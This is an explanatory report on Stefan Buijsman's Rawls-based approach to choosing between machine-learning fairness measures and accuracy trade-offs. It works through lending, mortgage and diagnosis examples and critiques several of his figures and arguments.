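# Stefan Buijsman on choosing between fairness measures in machine learning

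## Fairness measures and why they cannot all be met

Banks, hospitals and employers use machine learning, software that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, to help decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis or a job interview. Such a system can treat one group of people worse than another without anyone intending it. To detect this, researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures, which are numerical comparisons of a system's decisions or mistakes across groups. A system that does well on one measure will usually do badly on another, and correcting the system may also make its predictions worse, so whoever builds or audits it has to choose which measures to prioritize.

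Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has worked on how to make that choice. According to 4TU's profile page *Stefan Buijsman*, he studied computer science and philosophy in Leiden, finished a doctorate in the philosophy of mathematics at Stockholm at age 20, and co-founded the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, which translates ethical values into design requirements for engineers. In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) asks which measure deserves most attention in a given context and how much accuracy is worth sacrificing for it. His answer draws on the political philosopher John Rawls.

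### Discrimination through stand-ins

Deleting ethnicity from a bank's data often fails to prevent discrimination by ethnicity. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, postcode is a good predictor of ethnicity, so a model that learns to mark down certain postcodes also marks down an ethnic group. Buijsman calls this indirect discrimination. The system disadvantages one group (residents of certain postcodes) and thereby a second group with strongly correlated features (people of a certain ethnicity), even though it never refers to the second group.

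Deleting the postcode as well may not help much. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that many features, each only faintly related to group membership, can together reveal it. One visit to pinterest.com is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history is fairly strong evidence. Deletion also makes the system harder to check. In an interview with Delta, the TU Delft magazine, Buijsman gives the example of a government that does not record nationality, to protect privacy, and so cannot find out whether its system treats people with a second nationality differently.

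Fairness measures avoid the stand-in problem because they are based only on results. They require group labels for the people in the test data but not an explanation of how the model reached its decisions, so they detect both direct and indirect discrimination. For the same reason, they cannot distinguish a spiteful lender from a neutral one working in an unequal society.

### The measures

Take a bank that approves or refuses loans. Every decision falls into one of four boxes.

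| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank approves** | True positive: a correct approval | False positive: a loan the applicant cannot afford |
| **Bank refuses** | False negative: a good borrower turned away | True negative: a correct refusal |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers the bank approves. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters the bank approves. Each fairness measure requires a rate of this kind to be the same in every group.

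| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants whom the bank approves | Statistical parity, independence |
| Conditional demographic parity | The same share, among applicants alike in stated legitimate respects | Conditional statistical parity |
| Equal true positive rates | Share of repayers whom the bank approves | "Equal opportunity" |
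| Equal false positive rates | Share of defaulters whom the bank approves | Predictive equality |
| Predictive parity | Share who repay, among people with the same decision or score | Sufficiency |

Equalising true positive rates also equalises false negative rates, since the two add up to one. A system with equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates satisfies separation, also called equalized odds. The phrase "equal opportunity" has a much broader meaning in political philosophy, which is a good reason to avoid using it to name a statistic.

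The denominators in these measures are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the number of mistaken positives divided by the number of people *predicted* positive. For a bank, that is the default rate among approved loans, which predictive parity compares across groups. The correct denominator for the false positive rate is the number of people who would default, whether or not they were approved.

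Conditional demographic parity requires someone to decide which variables are legitimate to control for. If the bank may control for every variable it uses, the measure does not constrain its decisions at all. An employer could hide discrimination by setting an excessive educational requirement and comparing only the applicants who meet it.

### Where the conflict comes from

Write *p* for a group's base rate, here the share of its applicants who would repay. The bank approves some of the repayers and some of the defaulters, so for each group:

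approval rate = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)

Now suppose two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

difference in approval rates = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates

The right-hand side is zero only if the base rates match or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the bank approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, so its predictor is useless. In all other cases, no lender can equalize approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates at once. These are the three measures Buijsman names when he introduces the conflict.

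Some numbers help. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each; 800 people in Group A would repay and 500 in Group B. In both groups the bank approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. Group A then gets 720 + 40 = 760 loans and Group B gets 450 + 100 = 550. The gap of 21 percentage points is 0.7 (the difference between TPR and FPR) times 0.3 (the difference in base rates). Predictive parity fails too: 40 of Group A's 760 borrowers default, or 5.3%, against 100 of Group B's 550, or 18.2%. The general formula for the share of approved applicants who repay is

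TPR × *p* / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

and with equal, nonzero error rates it moves with the base rate.

Suppose the bank closes the approval gap by raising Group B to 760 loans, while still approving 90% of its repayers. Only 450 of those loans go to repayers, so the other 310 go to people who will default. Group B's false positive rate rises to 62%, compared with 20% in Group A, and about 41% of its borrowers default. The bank can equalize approval rates, but in this case doing so harms applicants in Group B, whom the policy was meant to help.

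Buijsman supports the impossibility claim with a well-known theorem about a slightly different set of conditions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) consider systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Their work was motivated by a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news site ProPublica had reported that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Later analyses found that a given score was about equally predictive for both groups. The theorem explains why both findings could be true at once.

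Kleinberg and colleagues prove that three fairness conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the predicted property, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class is the same requirement for people who lack the property.

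The proof is short enough to run on the loan example. Calibration forces the scores in a group to add up to the number of repayers in it. Let *x* be the average score of defaulters and *y* the average score of repayers; the balance conditions make both the same in the two groups. Then:

Group A: 200*x* + 800*y* = 800

Group B: 500*x* + 500*y* = 500

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every defaulter scores zero and every repayer scores one. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many other solutions.

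The theorem also holds approximately, in that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Buijsman's citation is a little loose, because his own three measures are closer to a remark that Kleinberg and colleagues add after the proof, but the conflict is real. They observe that equal average scores for whole groups are incompatible with the two balance conditions when base rates differ, provided that repayers and defaulters have different average scores, as in the derivation above.

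His illustration is less secure. Buijsman writes that a lender cannot give loans to men and women at equal rates and also have them default at equal rates, as long as their income distributions differ. But if the bank could identify 400 people in each of the two groups above who were certain to repay, and lent only to them, both groups would get loans at a rate of 40% and nobody would default, so both equalities would hold.

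The problem is that the bank accepts 50% of Group A's repayers (400 of 800) but 80% of Group B's (400 of 500). In general, if both groups have the same approval rate *a* and the same share *v* of borrowers who repay, each group's true positive rate is *a* × *v* / *p*, where *p* is its base rate. These rates can match only if the base rates do, so when base rates differ, a conflict arises once the lender must also accept repayers at equal rates. Buijsman may have assumed a requirement like this, since he explains the example by saying that the lower-income group "cannot afford as many loans". A bank that lends to everyone who can afford it has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, and his claim is correct for that bank.

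A requirement on the people the bank refuses would work equally well. In the example, 400 of the 600 people refused in Group A would have repaid, against 100 of 600 in Group B. Barocas and colleagues prove that demographic parity conflicts with predictive parity whenever base rates differ, provided that predictive parity covers both refusals and approvals. A group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its approved and refused applicants, weighted by the share of applicants in each category. If the groups have the same repayment rates in both categories and the same share of approvals, their base rates must also be the same.

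### What a fairness measure costs in accuracy

The second difficulty Buijsman raises is that enforcing a fairness measure can make a system less accurate. He says this happens because the measure forces the system to treat two groups the same way even where they differ, for instance in income, and so to ignore information that would have improved its predictions.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) formalise the decision about whom to detain before trial. Detention is the "positive" decision, so a false positive is a person detained needlessly. Let *c* be the loss from detaining one person, in units where preventing one violent crime is a gain of 1. If a defendant would commit a violent crime with probability *r* when released, the expected net gain from detention is *r* − *c*. The best policy is therefore to detain everyone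 whose risk is at least *c*, whatever group they belong to. When *c* is one half, this policy also makes the fewest mistakes.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best policy under demographic parity, or under equal false positive rates, also uses risk thresholds, but generally a different one for each group. The loss comes from treating people whose risk falls between the thresholds differently depending on their group. For example, a court that detains white defendants above a 10% risk and black defendants above a 20% risk will detain some white defendants who are less dangerous than black defendants it releases.

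They estimated the size of the loss with records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with each rule set to detain 30% of them. Compared with a single threshold, violent crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 9% under demographic parity, 7% under equal false positive rates, and 4% under demographic parity among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions. But the single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

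Buijsman says that optimising a fairness measure often "greatly reduces" accuracy, and cites *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, in which Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) compared methods of enforcing fairness on seven credit datasets. Their conclusion is milder than his. They warn that strict demographic parity can reduce predictive performance so much that a lender's business becomes unsustainable, but they also find that a lender can approximately satisfy several measures at once and bring discrimination down to a reasonable level at relatively low cost.

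*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) claims that, in general, demographic parity tends to reduce accuracy, while measures based on error rates often reduce it little or not at all. Barocas and colleagues report an analysis of American credit scores that found the same order for profit, with a single threshold earning the most, equal error rates the next most and demographic parity the least. The Broward figures, 9% against 7%, suggest that the claim about error rates is too optimistic as a general rule.

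A correction also does not always achieve the fairness it aims for. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a standard tool that sets a separate threshold for each group, using models from eight evaluations in areas including lending, healthcare and education. The tool narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of 14 cases where it was initially large, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it was already small. The five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on separate data, so they may be due more to measurement than to the method.

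In some cases, a fairness constraint does not make decisions worse. The best thresholds for two groups can be the same, though Corbett-Davies and colleagues think an exact match is unlikely in practice. A more important exception is a system that was making poor use of the available information. Their theorem compares the best possible decisions with and without a constraint, given fixed estimates of risk, but better data can improve those estimates.

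Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found this in American property taxes, using 26 million sales from about 95% of counties. Assessors who know little about a house tend to guess close to the local average, which overtaxes cheap homes and undertaxes expensive ones. In simulated models, adding property features improved accuracy in most cases, and the gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Fairness here meant that owners of cheaper homes do not pay a larger share of their home's value. This is not one of the group measures in the table above, so the result does not transfer directly to loans. It does show that a system can be well inside the Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving either fairness or accuracy worsens the other. Smith and colleagues leave open whether assessors would eventually reach such a frontier.

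## Other ways to choose, and why Buijsman wants a theory of justice

Buijsman makes two demands on any method for choosing between fairness measures. First, it must guide action by leading to a particular measure and a particular trade-off with accuracy in a given case. If several options remain, they must be equally good, so that nobody has a fairness-related reason to prefer one. Second, it must supply reasons, based on ideas about fairness or justice, for thinking that its answer is the best one. Without such reasons, a bank will find its choice hard to defend, and society may not accept it.

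Someone could choose between two fairness measures by tossing a coin, but that would give no reasons for the choice. An essay on the value of equality might offer many reasons and still not settle which measure to use. A common practice in machine learning is to publish a "model card", which lists a system's accuracy and its results on several fairness measures. This informs a discussion, but as Buijsman notes, it is not a method for making the choice.

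### A tree of questions

Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, offer a decision tree called the Fairness Compass. They work at the insurer AXA and wrote it for people choosing a measure for an actual product. The user answers questions about the application, and each answer rules out some of the measures until one is left. An online version lets the user attach a reason to each answer, so a customer or regulator who dislikes the result can see which answer to dispute.

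The tree clearly guides action. Buijsman takes the bank loan through it twice and gets two different measures.

| Question | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a policy of boosting underprivileged groups? | Yes | No |
| Should groups get equal numbers of loans, or loans in proportion to their size? | In proportion | – |
| Should the measure reflect different base rates? | – | Yes (Buijsman leaves this step out) |
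| Can the bank find out who truly repays? | – | Yes, eventually |
| Does fairness depend more on precision or on recall? | – | Recall |
| Which type of error matters most? | – | False positives |
| **Result** | **Demographic parity** | **Equal false positive rates** |

Ruf and Detyniecki treat the missing step as the next crucial question for anyone without a boosting policy. If the bank decides to treat base rates as equal, only demographic parity and its variants remain. One reason they give for doing so, even when the data show a difference, is that the difference comes from historical discrimination. So a bank that has no boosting policy, but blames past discrimination for one group's lower repayment rate, must still choose among the parity measures. Buijsman's summary of the tree omits this step, but the step supports his argument, because it raises a question about justice that the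 tree does not answer.

The later questions are not much easier. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest precision where a positive decision punishes people and recall where it helps them. But a loan helps a borrower who can repay and hurts one who cannot. For loans, they favour recall, which they describe as approving creditworthy applicants at an equally high level in every group, meaning equal true positive rates. Buijsman also answers "recall", but then names false positives as the error that matters most, and so arrives at a different measure.

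Lee, Floridi and Singh (2020) point out in *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* that a lender can observe repayment only for the loans it grants. It therefore has to estimate part of the denominator of its false positive rate.

Buijsman mainly worries that well-meaning people can follow the tree and choose a measure that works against their intentions. In a simulation he cites, demographic parity can leave the disadvantaged group worse off by giving it more loans it cannot repay, even though the first route, which leads to that measure, looks generous. He therefore wants an independent way to check the tree and people's answers to its questions. Ruf and Detyniecki would probably not object, since they say the tree is meant to assist a decision, not to impose one solution.

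The bank's mistake on the first route is partly factual, though. The bank could not have used a theory of justice to predict how many of the extra borrowers would default. At most, it could have learned from the theory that it needed to find this out.

### Finding the efficient options

A second family of methods calculates the Pareto frontier. Little, Weylandt and Allen (2022), in *To the Fairness Frontier and Beyond*, do this for any collection of models and any group fairness measure. They sort the models from fairest to least fair and keep a model only if it is more accurate than every fairer one. Suppose a bank has four models, with fairness and accuracy both scored out of 100:

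- Model 1: fairness 100, accuracy 60
- Model 2: fairness 95, accuracy 74
- Model 3: fairness 90, accuracy 72
- Model 4: fairness 80, accuracy 78

Model 3 is ruled out because Model 2 is both fairer and more accurate. This narrows the choice and requires no moral theory beyond the assumption that more fairness and more accuracy are both good. But the procedure does not rank the three remaining models.

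Buijsman says these methods help immensely in identifying the options, but he has two objections. First, someone has to choose the fairness measure before the calculation starts, so a bank could correctly compute the frontier for demographic parity and still harm its borrowers. Second, someone has to choose a point on the frontier afterwards, anywhere from maximum accuracy with little fairness to full fairness with much lower accuracy.

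Little and colleagues have a partial reply to the second objection. To compare whole families of models, they average the best achievable accuracy over all levels of fairness, giving some levels more weight than others. They prove that, under standard assumptions from economics, some set of weights will represent any person's preferences about the trade-off, even those of a person who cares only about accuracy. The theorem shows how to represent preferences but gives no reason to hold one set over another. Little and colleagues leave finding people's actual weights to future work.

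*Beyond incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method, which lets users move gradually between the three conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues proved incompatible: calibration and the two balance conditions. Users set a weight for each condition. The method calculates how a group's scores would have to be distributed to satisfy each condition, then blends the three distributions according to the weights. It does this using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. This produces a rule for adjusting the scores of new applicants.

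Zehlike and colleagues argue that the law often requires a balance between conflicting interests, and that giving one criterion absolute priority might itself be unlawful. This partly challenges Buijsman's framing of the problem, which is mostly about which single measure to prioritize. A legal duty to balance is a reason of a sort, but it does not determine the weights. Zehlike and colleagues assume that decision makers will set those within the limits of the law, so the value choice stays open.

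Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, characterise the frontier over all possible decision rules for one fairness score at a time. The score can depend on how much people gain or lose from decisions and can follow different theories of justice. An egalitarian score measures the gap in average benefit between groups, while a Rawlsian score is the average benefit of the worst-off group.

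One of their examples shows that an efficient option can be a bad one. The decision maker gains 1 from a correct positive decision and loses 0.5 from a wrong one. The person affected gains or loses 1, as with a treatment that saves sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. Fairness is egalitarian here, so the aim is to shrink the gap between two groups. Along most of the frontier, the best rule treats the members of one group who are less likely to be sick.

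This odd result follows from the arithmetic. Refusing a patient who is certainly sick takes 1 unit of benefit from the group, and the decision maker loses 1. Refusing a patient with an 80% chance of being sick takes away 0.6, and the decision maker loses 0.7, which is more per unit of benefit removed. So the decision maker loses least by lowering the better-off group towards the other through refusing the patients who most need treatment. This would not improve a Rawlsian score, because it does not change the position of the worst-off group.

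The theory of justice also affects the size of the trade-off. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) compares lending rules by their value to the lender, to the applicants and to a "social planner", whose goals encode a theory of justice. On a German credit dataset, rules with separate thresholds for each group kept about 98% of the lender's maximum expected profit under a Rawlsian notion of fairness. Removing all inequality under an egalitarian notion left the lender with less than 75% of that profit.

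These two papers partly meet Buijsman's objection, since they let a theory of justice enter the calculation directly. But somebody still has to pick the theory, decide how much each outcome is worth to the people affected, and choose a point on the frontier. Gupta and colleagues admit that the values of outcomes may be contested and deliberately recommend no single policy. In their view, every efficient policy "represents a legitimate normative choice". Buijsman's first demand is stricter, because it allows several options to remain only if they are equally good.

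In practice, a designer with limited data can only approximate the frontier. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how close this approximation can get and find that its errors affect the welfare of different groups unequally.

In a 2025 experiment by Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, people shown a utility-based framework chose different metrics. This is evidence of how people respond to guidance, but it cannot show whether the framework is right or which choice was better justified.

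### Putting the stakes in concrete terms

Is a 3% improvement in predictive parity worth more than a 5% improvement in equalized odds? Lee and colleagues raise this question to show how little the standard measures tell a lender about what is at stake. They propose that organisations define their own "Key Ethics Indicators", which are measurable ethical goals for a particular use, in six steps:

1. Define success in ethical terms, including the benefits of accuracy, the harms of each kind of error and any rights at stake.
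2. Identify the inequalities behind the differences in outcome, such as differences in family wealth or discrimination in the job market.
3. Identify biases that arise while building and using the system.
4. Design remedies, which need not be technical. A lender that advertises too little in minority neighbourhoods can change its marketing.
5. Turn the goals into numbers, build several models and calculate the trade-offs.
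6. Select the model that best reflects the decision-maker's values and priorities.

Their example uses two indicators for mortgage lending: the total expected value of loans and the share of black applicants whom the lender refuses. Of five algorithms, random forest does better than naive Bayes on both indicators, so choosing between those two is easy. Choosing between a decision tree and logistic regression is harder, because the decision tree leads to $15.6 million more in loans, equivalent to 103 loans of median value, but raises the refusal rate for black applicants by 3.8 percentage points.

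A manager can argue about those numbers far more easily than about a gap in equalized odds. The procedure also covers concerns that no group measure captures, such as the privacy of applicants who must hand over their browsing history because they have no credit history. Buijsman agrees that these are good things to consider, but he complains that the sixth step, where someone chooses, comes with very little guidance. Lee and colleagues survey many philosophical positions on inequality without adopting one.

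I think the wording of the sixth step makes the problem worse than he suggests.

The step leaves the choice to the decision-maker's own values, so a lender who didn't care about refusals of black applicants could follow all six steps correctly and pick the decision-tree model. The records would show the lender's values, but not whether they were defensible.

### Scoring options on several moral principles

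Loi and Christen (2021) try to close this gap with a method that produces a ranking. According to Buijsman, they score each algorithm on six principles. Three concern discrimination based on features people do not choose, such as gender; on features that depend on other people's choices, such as the colour of a car where colour correlates with accident rates; and on unjust statistical facts. The other three are utilitarianism (maximise total welfare), prioritarianism (give extra weight to the worse off) and egalitarianism (reduce inequality). The algorithm that does worst on a principle might score −100, a better one −50 and an ideal one 0. The user then estimates how likely each principle is to be true, multiplies the scores by those probabilities and adds them up.

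In an invented example with three of the principles, Model A is more accurate, while Model B discriminates less by gender and does more for poor applicants.

| Principle | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No discrimination on unchosen features | −100 | −50 |
| Utilitarianism | 0 | −100 |
| Prioritarianism | −100 | 0 |

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are:

Model A: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = −70

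Model B: 0.5 × (−50) + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.2 × 0 = −55

Model B scores higher. If the user swaps the first two probabilities, Model A scores higher, with −50 against Model B's −65. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, both models score −60.

This method has the advantage of giving an answer without requiring anyone to commit to a single moral theory. But Buijsman objects that there are no clear guidelines for assigning the scores and no principled way to set the weights. The example supports both objections. Model B gets −100 for utilitarianism because it is the worse of the two, and it would get the same score whether its lower accuracy harmed society a little or a lot. As for the weights, it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that utilitarianism has a 30% chance of being true rather than 50%.

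He adds that the method may replace a hard question with a harder one. A bank may be able to judge whether false positives or false negatives harm its customers more, but it is poorly placed to judge between utilitarianism and egalitarianism in general. Loi and Christen also allow a version without probabilities, which accepts an option only when all the principles support it. The principles conflict in the example, so that version gives no answer.

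### Why a mid-level theory

Buijsman concludes that the philosophical methods are vague because they try to include every perspective, so he works out a single theory in detail instead. In *Ethics of AI*, a 2025 handbook chapter, Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven argue more generally about which kind of theory to use. They find each of the three main traditions in ethics useful but too coarse for designing a system.

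Virtue ethics, which is about good character, can lead a developer to ask whether the design process was honest and gave those affected a say, but it does little to settle a specific trade-off. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, but an instruction to optimise a system's impact is not much help during development, when the impact is still hard to foresee. Deontology, which is about duties and rights, usually lacks the detail needed to decide how far one person's right should give way to another's.

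Buijsman and colleagues therefore recommend "mid-level" theories, which are less abstract, easier to test and concerned with how people deal with one another and with institutions. Rawls's theory of justice is one of their examples, because it is specifically about how society should distribute benefits and burdens. They stress that applying such a theory takes empirical research and detailed knowledge of the field. For instance, people in need have a right to social benefits, but nobody has a comparable right to a bank loan, so a fair way of handling bias in a system used for benefits may be wrong for one used for loans.

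The argument is convincing as a case for more specific theories, but not for Rawls's in particular. The same list includes Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which looks at what people are able to do and be, and Richard Posner's economic theory of law, which is broadly utilitarian. These could well lead to different lending rules. Buijsman presents his work on Rawls as a first step and hopes that others will do the same for other theories.

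## Buijsman's rules for loans, diagnosis and hiring

Buijsman draws on a 2001 restatement of Rawls's theory, which has two principles. The first gives every person the same full set of basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to jobs and offices that everyone has a fair chance of reaching (fair equality of opportunity) and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society (the difference principle).

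When these demands conflict, basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the difference principle. So a society must not close off careers to poor children in order to make poor families richer.

The difference principle is about how well off people are in absolute terms. If one policy gives the poor 10 and the rich 12, and another gives the poor 11 and the rich 20, the second is better under the principle, despite the larger gap. Most fairness measures compare groups, so they can rank the first policy higher. Buijsman criticises "MinMax fairness" for this. Barsotti and Koçer derived that measure from Rawls, and under it a model is fair if it makes no more systematic errors for one subgroup than for the others.

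In a later chapter, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, set the liberties aside as less relevant to systems that decide on jobs or insurance premiums. That leaves two rules:

- **The parity rule** covers access to offices and positions, mainly through hiring and education. Use a parity measure, usually conditional demographic parity, and check it by estimating the effect on people's absolute welfare.
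- **The welfare rule** covers everything else. Choose whatever leaves the worst-off with the highest absolute welfare. In practice, this means focusing on the fairness measure with the biggest impact on their welfare, and giving up accuracy only where they gain from it.

Rawls wrote his principles for the institutions of a whole society, and Buijsman assumes that they can also guide a single bank or hospital. He adds that an audit should consider people of low socio-economic status as a separate group. Fairness research has mostly overlooked them because it grew out of concerns about discrimination based on traits such as race and gender.

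### Loans

Loans fall under the welfare rule. The main evidence Buijsman uses is a simulation from 2018. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled a bank that lends to everyone above a credit-score threshold, which may differ between groups, and calculated how its lending changes each group's average score. A repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score, a default takes away 150, and a refusal changes nothing. If an applicant repays with probability *r*, the expected change from a loan is

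75*r* − 150(1 − *r*) = 225*r* − 150

This is positive when *r* is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank profits only from applicants with *r* above four fifths. In this model, a bank that cares only about profit does not lower a group's average score, but it refuses some people whom a loan would probably help.

Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to compare three lending policies: maximum profit, maximum profit with equal approval rates (demographic parity), and maximum profit with equal true positive rates. When a default cost the bank four times its gain from repayment, demographic parity led it to make so many bad loans to black applicants that their average score fell. This did not happen when a default cost ten times the gain. The other two policies did not lower the average in either setting.

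They never tested equal false positive rates, because they limited themselves to the three policies for clarity, though their mathematics probably extends to others. Yet Buijsman says the bank needs equal false positive rates to prevent the harm they observed. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also write that the disparity in defaults does not occur under this measure. That is true only if "disparity" means a difference in false positive rates. In the worked example at the start of this report, both groups had a false positive rate of 20%, but 5.3% of Group A's borrowers defaulted, compared with 18.2% of Group B's.

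If anything, the simulation favours equal true positive rates, which had about the same effect on black applicants' scores as maximising profit. But Liu and colleagues prove that this measure can also do harm under other conditions, and that neither it nor demographic parity is better in every setting. When they chose the numbers 75 and 150, they assumed that false positives are the most harmful outcome. The assumption is reasonable, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp present it as a finding from simulations.

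The other study comes from the mortgage market. Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022), in *AI and Housing Discrimination*, trained a model on American mortgage applications from 2019 to predict whether lenders would approve them. They then retrained it to satisfy demographic parity. The results for the test set were:

| | Original model | Model with parity |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, black applicants | 10.7% | 28.4% |
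| Approval rate, other applicants | 28.1% | 29.8% |
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Average loan, black applicants | $258,250 | $163,820 |
| False positives, all applicants | 4,551 | 21,039 |

Buijsman calculates that black applicants gained $1,273 million in loans while others lost $740 million. The first figure is wrong, because total loans to black applicants rose from about $1,219 million to $2,047 million, a gain of roughly $827 million. He seems to have multiplied the 7,772 extra loans by the new average loan size, forgetting that the average had fallen. The gain still exceeds the loss to others, but total lending rises by only about $90 million, instead of more than $500 million.

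This mistake does little damage to his argument, because he does not judge mortgage lending by its total. Lee, Floridi and Singh proposed total loan value and the refusal rate for black applicants as indicators, but he objects that both could improve while borrowers fall into debt. He would look at the net effect of correct and incorrect approvals on black applicants, provided the bank stays solvent.

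The more serious problem is that a "false positive" in this study is an applicant whom a real lender had refused, not necessarily one who would have defaulted. Buijsman suspects that more than half of the approved black applicants may be false positives, and concludes that a substantial number would end up in debt. The accuracy and approval figures support his guess about the count, since they imply about 7,170 false positives among the 12,494 approved, or 57%. But Zou and Khern-am-nuai did not observe repayment, and they suggest that future researchers follow borrowers to see who defaults. They also found that lenders were less likely to approve black applicants than similar applicants of other races. Some of the false positives are therefore probably good borrowers whom lenders had wrongly turned away, and the data cannot show how many.

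The average loan can fall because the model now approves more people who asked for less. The model cannot shrink anyone's loan, since it only approves or refuses applications and the loan amount is one of its inputs. Buijsman says that individual applicants were worse off, but the smaller average does not show this.

### Harmful mistakes and equal mistakes

Suppose false positives really are the most harmful outcome for poor applicants. It does not follow that their rate should be equal across groups. Take a disadvantaged group of 500 repayers and 500 defaulters, and count a repaid loan as +1 for the borrower and a default as −4. The bank has three options:

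| Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | False positive rate | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 5% | 300 − 100 = +200 |
| 380 | 40 | 8% | 380 − 160 = +220 |
| 450 | 150 | 30% | 450 − 600 = −150 |

If the better-off group has a false positive rate of 5%, equality requires the option worth +200, while the difference principle favours the one worth +220. If that group's rate is 30%, equality requires the last option, which is worse for the disadvantaged group than no lending.

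Under the difference principle, the bank should instead keep lending as long as the extra loans do more good than harm. With these numbers, that means at least four additional repayers for each additional defaulter. The calculation does not use the better-off group's error rate.

Buijsman partly concedes the point. In 2023 he wrote that a measure aimed at minimising false positives is the best place to start but may not give the best overall result, since a bank could avoid false positives by making almost no loans. In 2025, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp agreed that Rawls is not concerned with making the rates perfectly equal, but still thought it "very likely" that equal rates would also optimise welfare, because other measures did harm by increasing the disparity in false positives. In the simulation, though, only demographic parity did harm, in one of the two settings, and the harm came from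 the number of bad loans. They say that if equal rates turn out not to be best, the bank should maximise the disadvantaged group's financial position directly. That is the difference principle itself, and a bank that can follow it does not need equal rates.

A better defence of the focus on false positives is that the members who default may well be the poorest in the group. The calculation above treats the whole group as the worst-off and adds up its gains and losses, but the option worth +220 pushes 15 more members into default than the option worth +200. A bank that gave extra weight to the losses of those who default might prefer the more cautious policy. This is a reason to keep false positives low, but still not to equalise them across groups.

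Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also argue for keeping fairness measures on practical grounds, because developers already know how to build them into training, whereas training a system to improve people's finances is harder. It is less hard than they suggest, since Liu and colleagues had already described a rule that maximises the disadvantaged group's average score while capping the bank's loss of profit. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, built a training algorithm that constrains long-term impact directly. The user sets the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm will return an unfair model. Both methods need good predictions of how decisions affect people, and such predictions are often unavailable.

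### Diagnosis

For a system that diagnoses lung cancer, Buijsman expects false negatives to matter most. A false positive could lead to chemotherapy that does nothing for the patient's real illness, or makes it worse, but doctors can run independent tests before they start treatment. After a false negative, they may rule cancer out and lose time investigating other explanations. He therefore suggests equalising false negative rates.

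Buijsman admits that this is speculation, and that the answer depends on the disease and on whether anyone checks the system's output. Ideally, a hospital would use data on patients' outcomes, perhaps measured in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with health.

As with loans, the most harmful error is not necessarily the one whose rates should be equalised. Suppose one system misses 20% of cancers in poor patients and 10% in rich patients, and another misses 25% in both groups. The second has equal false negative rates, but it is worse for cancer patients in both groups. If the two systems are otherwise alike, the first is the better choice under the difference principle.

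Buijsman also says a system that was 99% accurate for the well-off but no better than chance for the worst-off would be unacceptable, even if it made more correct diagnoses in total. On the difference principle, the reason has to be that some alternative, such as an ordinary doctor, would serve the worst-off better, since the principle does not object to the gap itself.

When applying the difference principle to hospitals, Buijsman takes "the worst-off" to be people of low socio-economic status rather than the sickest patients, because the principle concerns society as a whole. The sickest may still deserve treatment first, since this probably benefits everyone, including the poor. But the welfare of the sickest doesn't ultimately determine whether the system is fair.

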